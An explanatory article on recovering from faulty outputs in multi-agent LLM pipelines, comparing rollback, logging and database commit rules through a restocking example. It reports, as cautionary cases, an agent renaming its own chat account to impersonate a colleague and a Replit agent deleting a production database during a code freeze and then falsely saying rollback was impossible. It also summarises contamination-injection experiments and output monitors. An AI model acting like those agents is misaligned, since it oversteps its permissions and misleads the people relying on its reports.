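# Undoing downstream actions after an upstream AI agent's output is found faulty

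## What is the problem when other agents have already used a faulty output?

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to a program that feeds it text, carries out the actions it specifies and tracks the work so far. It acts through tools, such as a database query, a payment service or an email account. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents share a task, and each works from what an earlier one produced. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for monitoring such pipelines, represents a pipeline as a chain of agents A₁ to Aₙ, where agent Aᵢ turns its predecessor's output zᵢ₋₁ into a new output zᵢ. An agent is upstream of those that use its output, directly or through others, and they are downstream of it.

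Suppose z₁ turns out to be wrong after the chain has finished. Replacing it with a correct value is easy, but doing so does not change z₂ to zₙ or undo what the downstream agents did because of the faulty value, such as adding rows to a database, ordering goods or messaging customers. Designers of databases and distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages) have faced the same problem for decades and have several ways of dealing with it. Their methods rest on assumptions that a language model may not meet, for instance that a program will do the same thing when it receives the same input again.

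### A misplaced decimal point

Suppose a company uses AI agents to restock a product on a budget of €6,000. The Reader looks up the supplier's unit price of €12.00 but records it as €1.20. The Planner divides the budget by the recorded price and chooses 5,000 units instead of 500. The Bookkeeper reserves €6,000 in a table that several agents share, the Buyer orders the 5,000 units, and the Mailer tells customers that stock is coming. Meanwhile, a Reporter that has no part in the purchase reads the table and reports how much of the budget the company has reserved. Someone discovers the error an hour later.

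At the true price the order costs €60,000, ten times the budget. The Bookkeeper's reservation would be €6,000 at either price, because 500 units at €12.00 cost the same as 5,000 units at €1.20. The Reporter's report is therefore right, even though it depends on a chain that began with a wrong price. Throwing out everything downstream of the Reader would discard this correct report, but inspecting only the table would reveal no problem, even though 5,000 units are on their way. The Mailer's message is partly right, because stock is coming either way but the company can pay for only a tenth of what it ordered.

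### Crashes and wrong outputs

If the Reader had crashed instead, it would have done little damage. The pipeline would have stopped before the Planner received a price, and whoever runs it could have seen this and restarted it from a checkpoint, a state saved before the crash. But when the Reader outputs a wrong price, it finishes normally, and every later agent does its own job correctly using that price.

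*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) uses three terms from the older literature on dependable computing to distinguish the stages. A fault is the candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a departure from what the system should deliver. Here the misreading is the fault, the recorded €1.20 is the error, and the order for 5,000 units is the failure.

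Multi-agent systems seem to fail more often by producing a wrong output than by giving no answer, at least on public test tasks. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In the 88 runs where they could measure the timing, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent, a tool or a verifier (a program, model or person that judges whether an output is acceptable) flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the bad state; typically, the system changed its next action but kept the underlying belief.

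Claude, a language model, annotated the transcript of each run under a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of agreement among human annotators. Claude did place the fault's origin within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the broad pattern of an early fault and a late symptom would probably hold even if many runs were relabelled.

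A fault may be found only a few steps late within one run, but it can be found weeks late in a system that runs all day. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that had been running continuously since March 2026. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated tests and checks mostly passed, and in roughly 70% of cases a person found the problem by reading the output. In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, a logging bug put the error message among the notes that a language model was about to summarise, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine digest. A failure that should have been visible can therefore turn into a plausible wrong output. Wu collected only silent failures, from a single system, so the figures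 show how long such failures can last but not how common they are.

A wrong figure also gets harder to recognise as it moves downstream. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of the first of four agents that together turn company filings into a financial report. They then had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at each stage, without access to the right answers. It caught 72.0% of the planted numbers in the first agent's output, 60.4% after the second agent had calculated with them, 53.2% after the third had written them up as prose and 50.9% after the fourth had reviewed the text. A mechanical checker that had the right figures caught more, but both missed 23.7% of the planted errors in the final report. GPT-4o is now an old model. The strongest model that Singh and Pawar tried, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0% at the first stage, but they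 only estimated its performance at the last stage, at 60 to 65%.

In the price example, anyone who compares "€1.20" with the price list can spot the error immediately. The error is harder to spot in "5,000 units" because the reader has no price to look up and has to know the budget, divide, and compare. "Stock is coming" doesn't even include a number to check.

### Where the effects lie

By the time anyone finds the wrong price, it has affected three places, and a repair that works in one may do nothing in the others.

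| Place | What is there after an hour | What can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' contexts and memories | The price of €1.20 and the figure of 5,000 units | Rollback: returning an agent to an earlier saved state |
| Shared data | The €6,000 reservation in the table | Restoring an earlier version, or writing a new value |
| The outside world | The order at the supplier, the messages in customers' inboxes | A further action, such as a cancellation or a second message |

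An agent's context is the text the model uses to produce its next output. Its memory is whatever the surrounding program stores and feeds back later. The company controls both, so they are the easiest things to reset, but resetting them is often not enough. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's context and memory would clear the false record that it had asked the right person, but its account would still have the wrong name and the message would still be in the wrong colleague's inbox.

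The annotator judged that restoring the agent to a point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The effects of most runs were also easy to deal with, because no agent touched a shared or third-party system in 92 of them. The sample therefore has almost no cases like the Buyer's order.

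Whether an effect outside the agents can be undone often depends on what someone arranged beforehand. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email, whereas a deleted server may be recoverable if a snapshot or backup exists. Vanlightly opens with the case of Jason Lemkin. A Replit agent deleted his production database during a code freeze and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, which is a good reason not to let the agent that caused the damage decide what is reversible.

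Older systems offer three main approaches. First, the company can check an output before anything uses it. For example, a verifier compares €1.20 with the price list while the Planner waits for the result. Second, the company can let the agents act at once and undo their work if a check later fails. Liang and colleagues propose a version in which a monitor examines an agent's output while later agents carry on. If the monitor finds an error with enough confidence, the system restores the agent's saved state, reruns the agent with a diagnosis in its instructions, and reroutes the downstream work. Third, the company can record what each result depended on, so that an hour later it can trace the Reader's mistake directly to everything that used it.

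All three approaches have drawbacks. Checking first delays every purchase, including the correct ones. Undoing has to leave the agents in a consistent state, with no orphan still relying on a message that the rollback has removed. At the supplier, undoing is possible only through compensation, a new action that offsets the order but doesn't erase the fact that it was placed. A dependence record identifies both the Reporter and the Buyer, but somebody still has to work out that only the Buyer's work needs correcting.

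### The 2026 cascade experiment

All of this would matter less if downstream agents usually caught upstream mistakes on their own. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang from the one above) includes a test of how far a bad input spreads. Persistent semantic entities are hidden state, such as a tool registered under a familiar name, that outlasts the task that created it and influences other sessions or agents.

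The test ran a Planner, an Executor, a Specialist and a Validator in sequence. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions and contexts. Wang injected contamination only at the Planner, so any contamination in the later agents' outputs had spread from one agent to another. The paper's contaminating material includes false facts (the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon), standing preferences (always recommend Python), overridden instructions and imposed personas. Combining five scenarios, three protective regimes and 20 task variations gave 300 runs, 100 per regime. Wang used another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, to judge whether each output reflected the injected content.

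| Protection between agents | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated | Mean number of agents contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% | 2.34 |
| Shadow Registry Validation | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.74 |
| M9 Adaptive | 4% | 60% | 0% | 0.72 |

Without protection, the number of contaminated runs rose along the chain, from 40 at the Planner to 47, 72 and then 75 at the Validator. At least one agent showed contamination in 78 runs. In 38 of those, the judge found no contamination in the Planner's output but did find it in a later agent's. If the judge was right about those 38 runs, a verifier that read only the Planner's output would have passed all of them.

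Both protections operate at each handover. Shadow Registry Validation compares what an agent passes on with trusted reference outputs. M9 Adaptive looks for anomalies, with thresholds that shift as it runs. Neither kept contamination out altogether, since some agent still showed it in 60% of runs, but they stopped nearly all of it from reaching the end. (Wang explains the 60% by the Planner's direct exposure to the injection, which is hard to square with a rate of 40% at the Planner when there was no protection at all.)

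The perfect score greatly overstates how well the check would work in practice, because the reference outputs dated from before the injection. Wang calls the result an upper bound. A company with such references would already have the right answer of 500 units on file. A more realistic check passes the output to a separate model call that has not seen the contaminated context. Wang tested this outside the pipeline on eight models, and it reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

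The 75% also doesn't carry over to pipelines in general, because it comes from only five synthetic scenarios. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into question-answering workflows of six shapes, including chains, votes and debates, on three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when the error entered at one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 when all the agents that read the shared input received the same error. These results aren't directly comparable with Wang's, because Yu and colleagues scored final answers while Wang looked for traces of the injected content, and a correct answer can still carry an injected preference. Even so, a single bad input does much less harm in some arrangements than in others, presumably because other agents still have a clean copy of the question.

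Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that explanation in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Four agents in sequence worked on 120 arithmetic problems, and each saw only its predecessor's message. A preset fault at the first stage, a bogus step with a wrong value, cut accuracy to 37%, 29% and 23% of the fault-free level on three of the four models tested. When the three later agents could also see the original problem, accuracy under the same fault was about 70% of the matching fault-free level on each of those models. On the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the fault did not detectably reduce accuracy, but that pipeline solved only a fifth of the problems even without the fault. The Planner that chose 5,000 units was in the same position as the agents that saw only their predecessor's message, since it had a price of €1.20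 but no price list.

Bu and colleagues could attribute the loss to the fault because every faulty run had a matching run without it. Injection is mainly useful for making this comparison, since the experimenter knows what went wrong and where. Wang's three regimes all received the injection, so the cascade experiment has no fault-free run to help separate real spread from the judge's false alarms. Injection also doesn't show how often a Reader would misread a price unprompted, or how long anyone would take to notice, because the experimenter chose the fault and knew of it from the start. All three experiments stop at the final answer, so none includes an order or a message that somebody then has to take back.

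## How do distributed systems return to a consistent state?

Suppose the company restores only the Reader, to a checkpoint from just before it looked up the price. The Reader runs again and this time records €12.00. In its new history, it never sent a price of €1.20. The Planner is now an orphan, because its context still contains that price and the 5,000 units it calculated from it.

Most methods for dealing with orphans come from research on computers that crash. It describes a system as a set of processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory and communicate only by sending messages. An agent and the program around it together form one process. The shared table can also be a process if writing to it counts as sending it a message and reading from it counts as receiving one.

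### Happens-before and consistent cuts

To work out which agents a rollback affects, one has to know which events could have influenced which others. Clock times are a poor guide, because clocks on different computers disagree and because a later event may have nothing to do with an earlier one. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, instead used three rules to define when an event a happens before an event b, written a → b:

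- If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. Suppose the Planner sends its figure separately to the Bookkeeper, the Buyer and the Mailer. The misreading happens before the order, because a chain of messages leads from the Reader through the Planner to the Buyer. The reservation and the order are concurrent because no chain of messages leads from one to the other, even if the Bookkeeper finished ten minutes before the Buyer.

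Happens-before shows only that one event could have influenced another. *Message Logging* (Alvisi and Marzullo, 1998) describes it as potential causality. The misreading happens before the Reporter's report, since the Reporter read the table after the Bookkeeper had written to it, but the report is still correct. The relation can therefore rule out any influence on an agent through the system's messages, but it can't establish that the agent's work is wrong.

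A cut divides the events of the whole system into a past and a future. If each process is drawn as a horizontal line with its events in order from left to right, a cut is a line drawn down through all of them, with the past on its left and the future on its right. The cut is consistent if, for every event in its past, all the events that happen before it are also in the past. To verify this, it is enough to check that no message is received in the past but sent in the future. A consistent state is the combined state of the processes at a consistent cut.

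Restoring only the Reader breaks this rule, because the Planner has then received a price that the Reader has not sent. Leaving the Reader as it is and restoring everything downstream to a point before the price arrived would not break the rule. The price would then be a message sent but not yet received, like any message in transit, and the system would only have to deliver it again, though the price would still be €1.20.

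If the Reader does roll back, the Planner has to roll back too. That removes the message about 5,000 units, so the Bookkeeper, the Buyer and the Mailer become orphans and must also roll back, followed by the table and the Reporter. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this rollback propagation.

### Taking a snapshot

All these agents can go back together only if their saved states are consistent with one another. Saving every state at the same instant would ensure this, but the processes share no clock. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. The photographers must combine several pictures taken at slightly different moments, without stopping the birds.

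Recording the states of processes and channels at badly chosen moments can produce an inconsistent picture of the system. In one of their examples, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the sender's state is recorded before it sends the token and the channel's state is recorded after, the combined record shows two tokens. If the channel's state is recorded before and the sender's after, it shows none. The two records must agree on which messages the sender had already sent.

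The algorithm achieves this with markers, special messages that separate what a process sent before it recorded its state from what it sent afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel on which the marker came as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels before any further messages.
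3. When a process that has already recorded its state receives a marker, it records that channel as containing whatever arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.
4. Recording is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel. The processes then pass on their records so that someone can assemble them.

Suppose the Planner has just sent "5,000 units" to the Buyer and starts a snapshot. It records its state, sends markers to the Buyer and the Mailer, and then tells the Mailer to write to the customers. The marker reaches the Mailer before this instruction, so the Mailer's recorded state doesn't include the instruction. Meanwhile, the Buyer receives "5,000 units", places the order, confirms this to the Planner, and only then receives its marker. The Buyer records its state, which shows the confirmation as sent, and sends a marker back.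 The Planner receives the confirmation before the marker, so it records the confirmation as a message in transit.

In the assembled snapshot, the Buyer has confirmed the order and the Planner has not yet instructed the Mailer. If the Planner actually gave that instruction before the Buyer confirmed, this combination never existed, but it could have, because the two events are concurrent and could have happened in either order. By swapping neighbouring concurrent events one pair at a time, Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have gone from the state in which the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to the state in which the snapshot ended. This is enough to restart the system from the recorded state, even if it was never in that state.

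The proof requires every channel to deliver all its messages in the order sent. If the Planner's instruction overtook the marker, the Mailer would record receiving an instruction that the Planner had not yet sent when it recorded its own state. If channels can reorder messages, Elnozahy and colleagues note that a process can attach the marker to every message it sends after recording its state.

### Independent checkpoints and the domino effect

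It would be simpler to let each process save its state whenever convenient, for instance when there is little to save, but the saved states may then be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the Planner and the Buyer discuss a purchase, and each saves its state right after reading a message, before working out a reply.

| Step | Planner | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Starts at P₀, sends m₁ | Starts at B₀ |
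| 2 | | Receives m₁, saves B₁, sends m₂ |
| 3 | Receives m₂, saves P₁, sends m₃ | |
| 4 | | Receives m₃, saves B₂, sends m₄ |
| 5 | Receives m₄, saves P₂ | Crashes |

The Buyer restarts from B₂, which it saved before sending m₄. The Planner had received m₄ by P₂, so it must return to P₁, which it saved before sending m₃. The Buyer had received m₃ by B₂, so it must return to B₁, which it saved before sending m₂. The Planner had received m₂ by P₁, so it must return to P₀, which it saved before sending m₁. The Buyer had received m₁ by B₁, so it must return to B₀. One crash has undone all the work, despite the four later checkpoints.

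This is the domino effect. Randell (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, traces the term to his 1975 paper. In this example, the agents could have avoided it by saving their states after each reply instead of before it. B₂ would then have recorded that m₄ was sent, and the Buyer's crash would not have affected the Planner. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a general rule that also prevents the domino effect: between two checkpoints, a process must receive all its messages before it sends any.

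When processes take checkpoints independently, the system also has to work out how far back to go. During normal operation, each message carries its sender's identity and the number of the sender's current interval between checkpoints, and the receiver stores both. After a crash, the recovering process collects all these records. It marks the states that the crash destroyed and everything that depends on them, then selects the last unmarked checkpoint for each process. These checkpoints form the recovery line.

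Coordinated checkpointing prevents the domino effect by making the processes save their states as a set. In the simplest version, a coordinator saves its own state and asks the other processes to save theirs. Each process stops, clears its channels of messages in transit, saves a tentative checkpoint and acknowledges. After receiving all the acknowledgements, the coordinator tells the processes to make the new checkpoints permanent and delete the old ones. The latest checkpoints are always consistent with one another, so a crash never sends a process back further than its latest one. If the Planner and the Buyer had done this between steps 3 and 4, they would have kept everything up to m₃.

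The snapshot algorithm gives the same protection without stopping the processes. Another version involves only the processes that have exchanged messages with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. A third option lets processes save when they like but forces additional checkpoints when information attached to incoming messages shows that the domino effect might be building up. This has worked less well than its designers hoped. Elnozahy and colleagues report experiments in which processes took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones. They conclude that coordinated checkpoints are better overall than independent ones, because coordinating adds negligible overhead compared with writing the states to storage.

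### Replaying from a log

The rollbacks in the table were necessary only because the restarted Buyer might not have sent the same m₄ again. With log-based recovery, it would have been certain to, and the Planner would not have had to roll back. Each process has a checkpoint and a log of what happened to it afterwards. After a crash, it restarts from the checkpoint and uses the log to repeat its steps until it reaches the state it had lost.

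This requires the piecewise-deterministic assumption. A process's execution must consist of stretches that each begin with a nondeterministic event, such as the arrival of a message, and then follow entirely from that event and the process's state. The system must also be able to identify every nondeterministic event and store enough information, called the event's determinant, to repeat it. Strom and Yemini's patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes the same requirement as "repeatable execution", meaning that a process that starts from the same state and receives the same messages in the same order always does the same thing.

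The order in which messages are read matters even when the messages are safe. Suppose the Bookkeeper can reserve at most €10,000 in total, and requests for €6,000 and €5,000 arrive at about the same time. It accepts whichever it reads first and refuses the other. If it crashed after approving the €6,000 and then reread the requests in the opposite order, it would refuse the purchase that the Buyer was already working on.

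For Alvisi and Marzullo, the determinant of a message's delivery has four parts: the sender, the sender's number for the message, the recipient, and the message's place in the order the recipient read its messages. It doesn't include the text, because a deterministic sender can produce the text again, though many systems store it anyway to save time. An agent whose language model samples its words is not deterministic in this sense, so each reply from the model would count as a nondeterministic event, and the log would have to contain the reply itself.

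Orphans can still arise if a crash destroys a determinant before it reaches stable storage, meaning storage that survives whatever failures the system is supposed to tolerate. Alvisi and Marzullo define when this happens. For a message m, Depend(m) is the set of processes whose state reflects the delivery of m, either because they received it or because they received a later message that the delivery happens before. Log(m) is the set of processes that have a copy of m's determinant in working memory. If every process in Log(m) crashes before the determinant is stable, nobody can repeat the delivery reliably, and any surviving process in Depend(m) is an orphan. To rule out orphans whichever processes crash, the following must hold at all times for every message:

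¬stable(m) ⇒ Depend(m) ⊆ Log(m)

Until the determinant is in stable storage, every process that depends on the message must have its own copy of the determinant. Logging protocols fall into three families according to how they treat this condition.

In **pessimistic logging**, the Bookkeeper finishes writing the determinant of the €6,000 request to stable storage before it sends the approval to the Buyer. Until then, no process but the Bookkeeper depends on the request, so |Depend(m)| ≤ 1. In a stricter version, the Bookkeeper doesn't even process the request until the write is complete. If the Bookkeeper crashes, it restarts from its latest checkpoint, reads the requests in the recorded order and sends the same approval again, which the Buyer can discard as a duplicate. No other process has to roll back. However, waiting for the write slows the system down even if nothing ever crashes.

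**Optimistic logging.** The Bookkeeper sends the approval at once and stores the determinant in the background. Usually the write finishes before anything crashes. If it doesn't, the system has to find the orphans and roll them back. (Time Warp, a method for running simulations in parallel, also acts first and rolls back when necessary.)

Strom and Yemini use dependency vectors to find the orphans. Each process numbers the messages it processes and keeps a vector with one entry per process. Process A's entry for process B is the number of the latest message processed by B that A's state depends on. A attaches its vector to everything it sends. The recipient takes the larger of the two vectors' numbers for each entry, and sets the entry for itself to the number of the message it is now processing.

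Each vector has entries for the Bookkeeper, the Buyer and the Mailer, in that order. The Bookkeeper processes the €6,000 request as its seventh message and sends the approval with the vector (7, 2, 0). The Buyer's vector is (5, 3, 0), and the approval is its fourth message, so its vector becomes (7, 4, 0). The Buyer then writes to the Mailer, whose vector changes from (5, 3, 1) to (7, 4, 2).

Now the Bookkeeper crashes, with determinants for only its first six messages in stable storage. It replays those six and reports that the seventh is lost. The Buyer and the Mailer each have a 7 in the first position, so both are orphans. Each restores a checkpoint taken before it depended on the lost message, then replays its own log up to the point where that dependence began. A process with a 6 or less in that position continues running. Because the Bookkeeper will eventually process another seventh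 message, each number is paired with a restart count that distinguishes the new seventh message from the old one.

A single crash can make a process roll back repeatedly if every process that rolls back announces it and the announcements arrive in an unlucky order. In an example from Elnozahy and colleagues, the i-th process after the crashed one rolls back 2ⁱ⁻¹ times, so the tenth rolls back 512 times. Announcing only the original crash, and not the resulting rollbacks, prevents this.

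In **causal logging**, the Bookkeeper sends the approval at once and attaches the determinant, which records that the €6,000 request was the seventh message it received. The Buyer stores a copy of the determinant and attaches another to its own message to the Mailer. Every process that depends on the request now has the determinant, so Depend(m) ⊆ Log(m) holds without any waiting. If the Bookkeeper crashes, the Buyer or the Mailer can supply the missing record. If all three crash, the determinant is lost along with every state that depended on it. The Bookkeeper can then read the two requests in either order without contradicting any other process, as long as nothing has left the system.

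The attached records would pile up if nothing limited them. Manetho, an early system of this kind, keeps a graph of all the nondeterministic events that led up to a message, but attaches only the part that the recipient doesn't yet have. A system that has to survive at most f crashes at once can also stop passing on a determinant when f + 1 processes have it, since at least one copy will survive.

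| | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting between processes | Until the determinant is in stable storage | None | None |
| Orphans after a crash | None | Possible until recovery is complete | None |
| Additions to each message | Few or none | A number or a whole vector | All determinants that might still be lost |
| Recovery work | The crashed process replays its own log | Processes trace orphans together and may go back several checkpoints | The crashed process replays with records from the survivors |

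When Elnozahy and colleagues wrote their survey, all commercial implementations of message logging were pessimistic because that makes recovery simpler, although causal logging looks best in theory. Rao, Alvisi and Vin, in *The Cost of Recovery in Message Logging Protocols*, were the first to compare the protocol families experimentally during recovery as well as in normal running. They found that optimistic protocols could be fast in both, although they are complex to implement and can create orphans. They also found that protocols that avoid orphans risked being slow in one or the other.

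For language-model agents, pessimistic logging is probably the sensible default. A model call often takes seconds, and storing a short record takes a tiny fraction of that, so the wait that troubled the designers of faster programs would hardly be noticeable. But the agent waits only for the record to be stored, and nobody checks the output during that time, for example by comparing €1.20 with the price list.

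### Releasing an external effect

All of these protocols can roll back a process, but not its effects on the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot undo printing a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. They model the outside world as a special process that never fails, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. In the restocking example, the supplier and the customers are part of this outside world.

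Suppose the Buyer places the order, and then both the Buyer and the Bookkeeper crash before either has stored the events that led to it. On restarting, the Bookkeeper reads the requests in the opposite order and refuses the €6,000, so this time the Buyer doesn't place an order. The agents are consistent with one another, but the supplier has an order that the company has no record of placing.

To prevent this, the system must hold back an external effect until it can guarantee that no later crash will roll it back past the state that produced the effect. This is called the output commit problem. In Strom and Yemini's design, a message may leave the system only when the determinants of all the messages it causally depends on are in stable storage. The Buyer, whose vector is (7, 4, 0), would have to wait until the Bookkeeper had stored its first seven determinants and the Buyer had stored its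 own first four.

The length of the wait depends on the protocol:

- With pessimistic logging, the earlier events are already in stable storage, so a process can release an effect without consulting any other.
- With causal logging, a process first has to store the records that it has collected, but it also needs no help from others.
- With optimistic logging, it has to ask other processes to store theirs.
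- With coordinated checkpointing alone, the processes have to take a new set of checkpoints before each release.
- With independent checkpoints, Elnozahy and colleagues list output commit as impossible.

They regard interaction with the outside world as the main remaining reason to use logs, since coordination between processes now adds little overhead. An agent that places orders and sends emails all day would need this kind of release for each one.

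Inputs from outside also need protection, because the system may not be able to get them again. The supplier's page may show a different price tomorrow. A common solution is to save every external input to stable storage before any process uses it. In the example, that record would show €12.00, so an hour later somebody could tell that the Reader had misread the page and that the supplier had not changed the price.

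### What recovery from a crash leaves out

The snapshot algorithm's proof does not consider crashes. The recovery protocols allow for crashes but assume that processes are fail-stop, meaning that a process that fails stops running. Alvisi and Marzullo also assume that the other processes can eventually detect that it has stopped. Elnozahy and colleagues explicitly exclude other kinds of failure.

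The Reader kept running after its mistake, and an hour later the pipeline is in a consistent state. The Planner has received a price that the Reader sent, and the Buyer has received a quantity that the Planner sent. Consistency requires only that the records of sending and receiving match, so a snapshot taken at this point would preserve the error.

Replay would also preserve the error. If the log contains the model's reply of €1.20, the restarted Reader will send €1.20 again, because the log is meant to reproduce what happened. If the log omits the reply and the Reader calls the model again, the price may come out right this time. How much a language model's replies vary between reruns has to be tested by experiment. But if the price changes, the Reader's new history no longer matches what the Planner received, and the Planner is an orphan again.

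The company may not have a clean state to return to. Coordinated checkpointing needs only one permanent checkpoint per process, and pessimistic logging lets a system delete everything from before the latest checkpoint. Deleting older states is safe when a process stops at the moment it fails. But if the agents save their states every ten minutes and someone discovers the wrong price after an hour, all the remaining checkpoints contain it. Some failures in the personal-assistant system that Wu studied went unnoticed for weeks, so recovering from them would have required keeping weeks of old checkpoints and logs.

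Some of these rollback techniques still work when the reason for going back is a wrong output. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted in 1978), which introduced the domino effect, was about errors caused by faulty design as well as by malfunctioning hardware. Once someone finds the wrong price, the company could treat the Reader's message as if a crash had destroyed it. Each agent would check its dependency vector, and those that depended on the message would go back to a checkpoint from before it arrived, if they still had one.

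This would correctly pick out the Planner, the Buyer and the Mailer, but it would also throw away the Bookkeeper's correct reservation and the Reporter's correct report. The order for 5,000 units would remain with the supplier even if the Buyer had followed the output commit rule, because the rule only prevents a crash from making the company lose track of an order it has placed. Stopping the order would have required checking the price against the price list before the order went out.

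## When is it worth checking an output before anyone uses it?

A check against the price list would have stopped the order for 5,000 units, but it would also have delayed every purchase with a correct price. Database designers face the same trade-off whenever one program needs to read a value that another program has written but might still roll back.

### Reading only committed data

A transaction is one run of a program that reads and writes a shared database. If it finishes normally, it commits, and the database makes its changes permanent. If something goes wrong first, it aborts, and the database has to undo its effects. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) point out in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a database textbook, that these include its effects on other transactions.

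Suppose x and y both start at 1. Transaction T₁ sets x to 2, and T₂ reads the 2 and sets y to 3. Then T₁ aborts. The database restores x to 1, but T₂ has used a value that should never have existed, so the database must also abort T₂ and restore y to 1. This is a cascading abort, the database version of rollback propagation. As UNSW's lecture notes *Schedule Properties* illustrate, a third transaction that had read y would also have to abort, even if it had never touched x.

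A schedule is the order in which the database carries out the operations of several transactions. Databases limit the damage from an abort by allowing only certain schedules:

| Schedule | Rule | What happens to T₂ if T₁ aborts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable | A transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed | It has to abort, and still can |
| Cascadeless | A transaction reads only values that committed transactions wrote | It has not read the 2, so it reads 1 and carries on |
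| Strict | A transaction neither reads nor overwrites a value until the transaction that wrote it has committed or aborted | It carries on, and the database can safely restore x to its earlier value |

If T₂ could commit before T₁ aborted, the database would have to either keep a result based on a false value or cancel a transaction it had guaranteed was permanent.

Strict schedules have the extra condition because databases usually undo a write by restoring the value it replaced. Suppose x is 1, T₁ sets it to 2, T₂ sets it to 3 without reading it, and T₁ aborts. Restoring the 1 would destroy T₂'s valid 3. If T₂ then aborts too, restoring the value it replaced would bring back T₁'s 2. Making T₂ wait for T₁ to finish before overwriting x prevents both errors.

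This waiting reduces how many transactions can run at once. Bernstein and colleagues still report that database designers avoid cascading aborts in practice, because tracking which transactions read from which others takes a lot of bookkeeping and one abort could force any number of other transactions to abort.

### A verifier between two agents

In the restocking pipeline, the company could treat the Reader's price as uncommitted until a verifier approves it. The Planner would wait for that approval under the cascadeless rule, much as a process under pessimistic logging waits for its log entry to be stored. Under the weaker recoverable rule, the Planner could calculate 5,000 units right away, but that figure would stay provisional until the verifier approved the price.

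A database transaction commits when it finishes normally, and Bernstein and colleagues assume that each transaction is correct if it runs alone. That assumption fails for the Reader, which finished normally but produced a wrong price. An ordinary database would have committed the €1.20, and the Planner would have used it without breaking the cascadeless rule. The rule helps only if an output must pass the check before it is committed, and even then it is only as reliable as the verifier.

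The database also has to track every dependence between transactions. In the textbook's model, transactions affect one another only through the database, and any messages between them have to be stored there. But a user may read an uncommitted result on a screen and type it into another transaction. If the first transaction then aborts, the database can't detect that the second should abort too. The usual remedy, as with output commit, is to hold back a transaction's output until the transaction commits.

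The company could hold back the order and the customer messages in the same way. This works less well when an agent needs a reply before it can continue. If the Buyer has to ask the supplier whether 5,000 units are in stock, it must either send the question before the check is complete or wait.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose an output is faulty with probability p, checking it takes V seconds, the downstream work takes D seconds, and undoing that work takes U seconds. The company can check first, or it can act early by starting the downstream work at the same time as the check. Assume for now that the verifier is always right and that correcting a faulty output takes R seconds under either policy. This model is illustrative, and the numbers below are made up.

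| | Check first | Act early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is correct | V + D | max(V, D) |
| Output is faulty | V + R + D | V + U + R + D |

If the output is correct, acting early saves V + D − max(V, D), which equals min(V, D). Call this m. If the output is faulty, acting early costs an extra U. On average, acting early is therefore faster when

(1 − p) · m > p · U

and the two policies take equally long when p = m / (m + U).

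With V = 20 and D = 60, m is 20 seconds. If undoing takes 30 seconds, the break-even point is 20/50 = 0.40, so acting early is faster unless more than 40% of outputs are faulty. If undoing takes 600 seconds, perhaps because someone has to phone the supplier, the break-even point falls to 20/620, or about 0.03.

A quick check should usually come first, because waiting for it adds little time. If looking up the price takes one second and undoing takes 30, the break-even error rate is 1/31, or about 0.03. If undoing takes no time, the break-even error rate is 1, so acting early is never slower, however often the outputs are wrong.

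The model includes only time, but acting early also wastes computation on work that is later discarded, and model calls cost money even when nobody is waiting for them. A bigger problem is that some harm can't be expressed as a value of U. If one purchase in 1,000 has a wrong price, acting early saves 20 seconds on each of the other 999, or about five and a half hours in total, which is probably not worth an irreversible order for €60,000.

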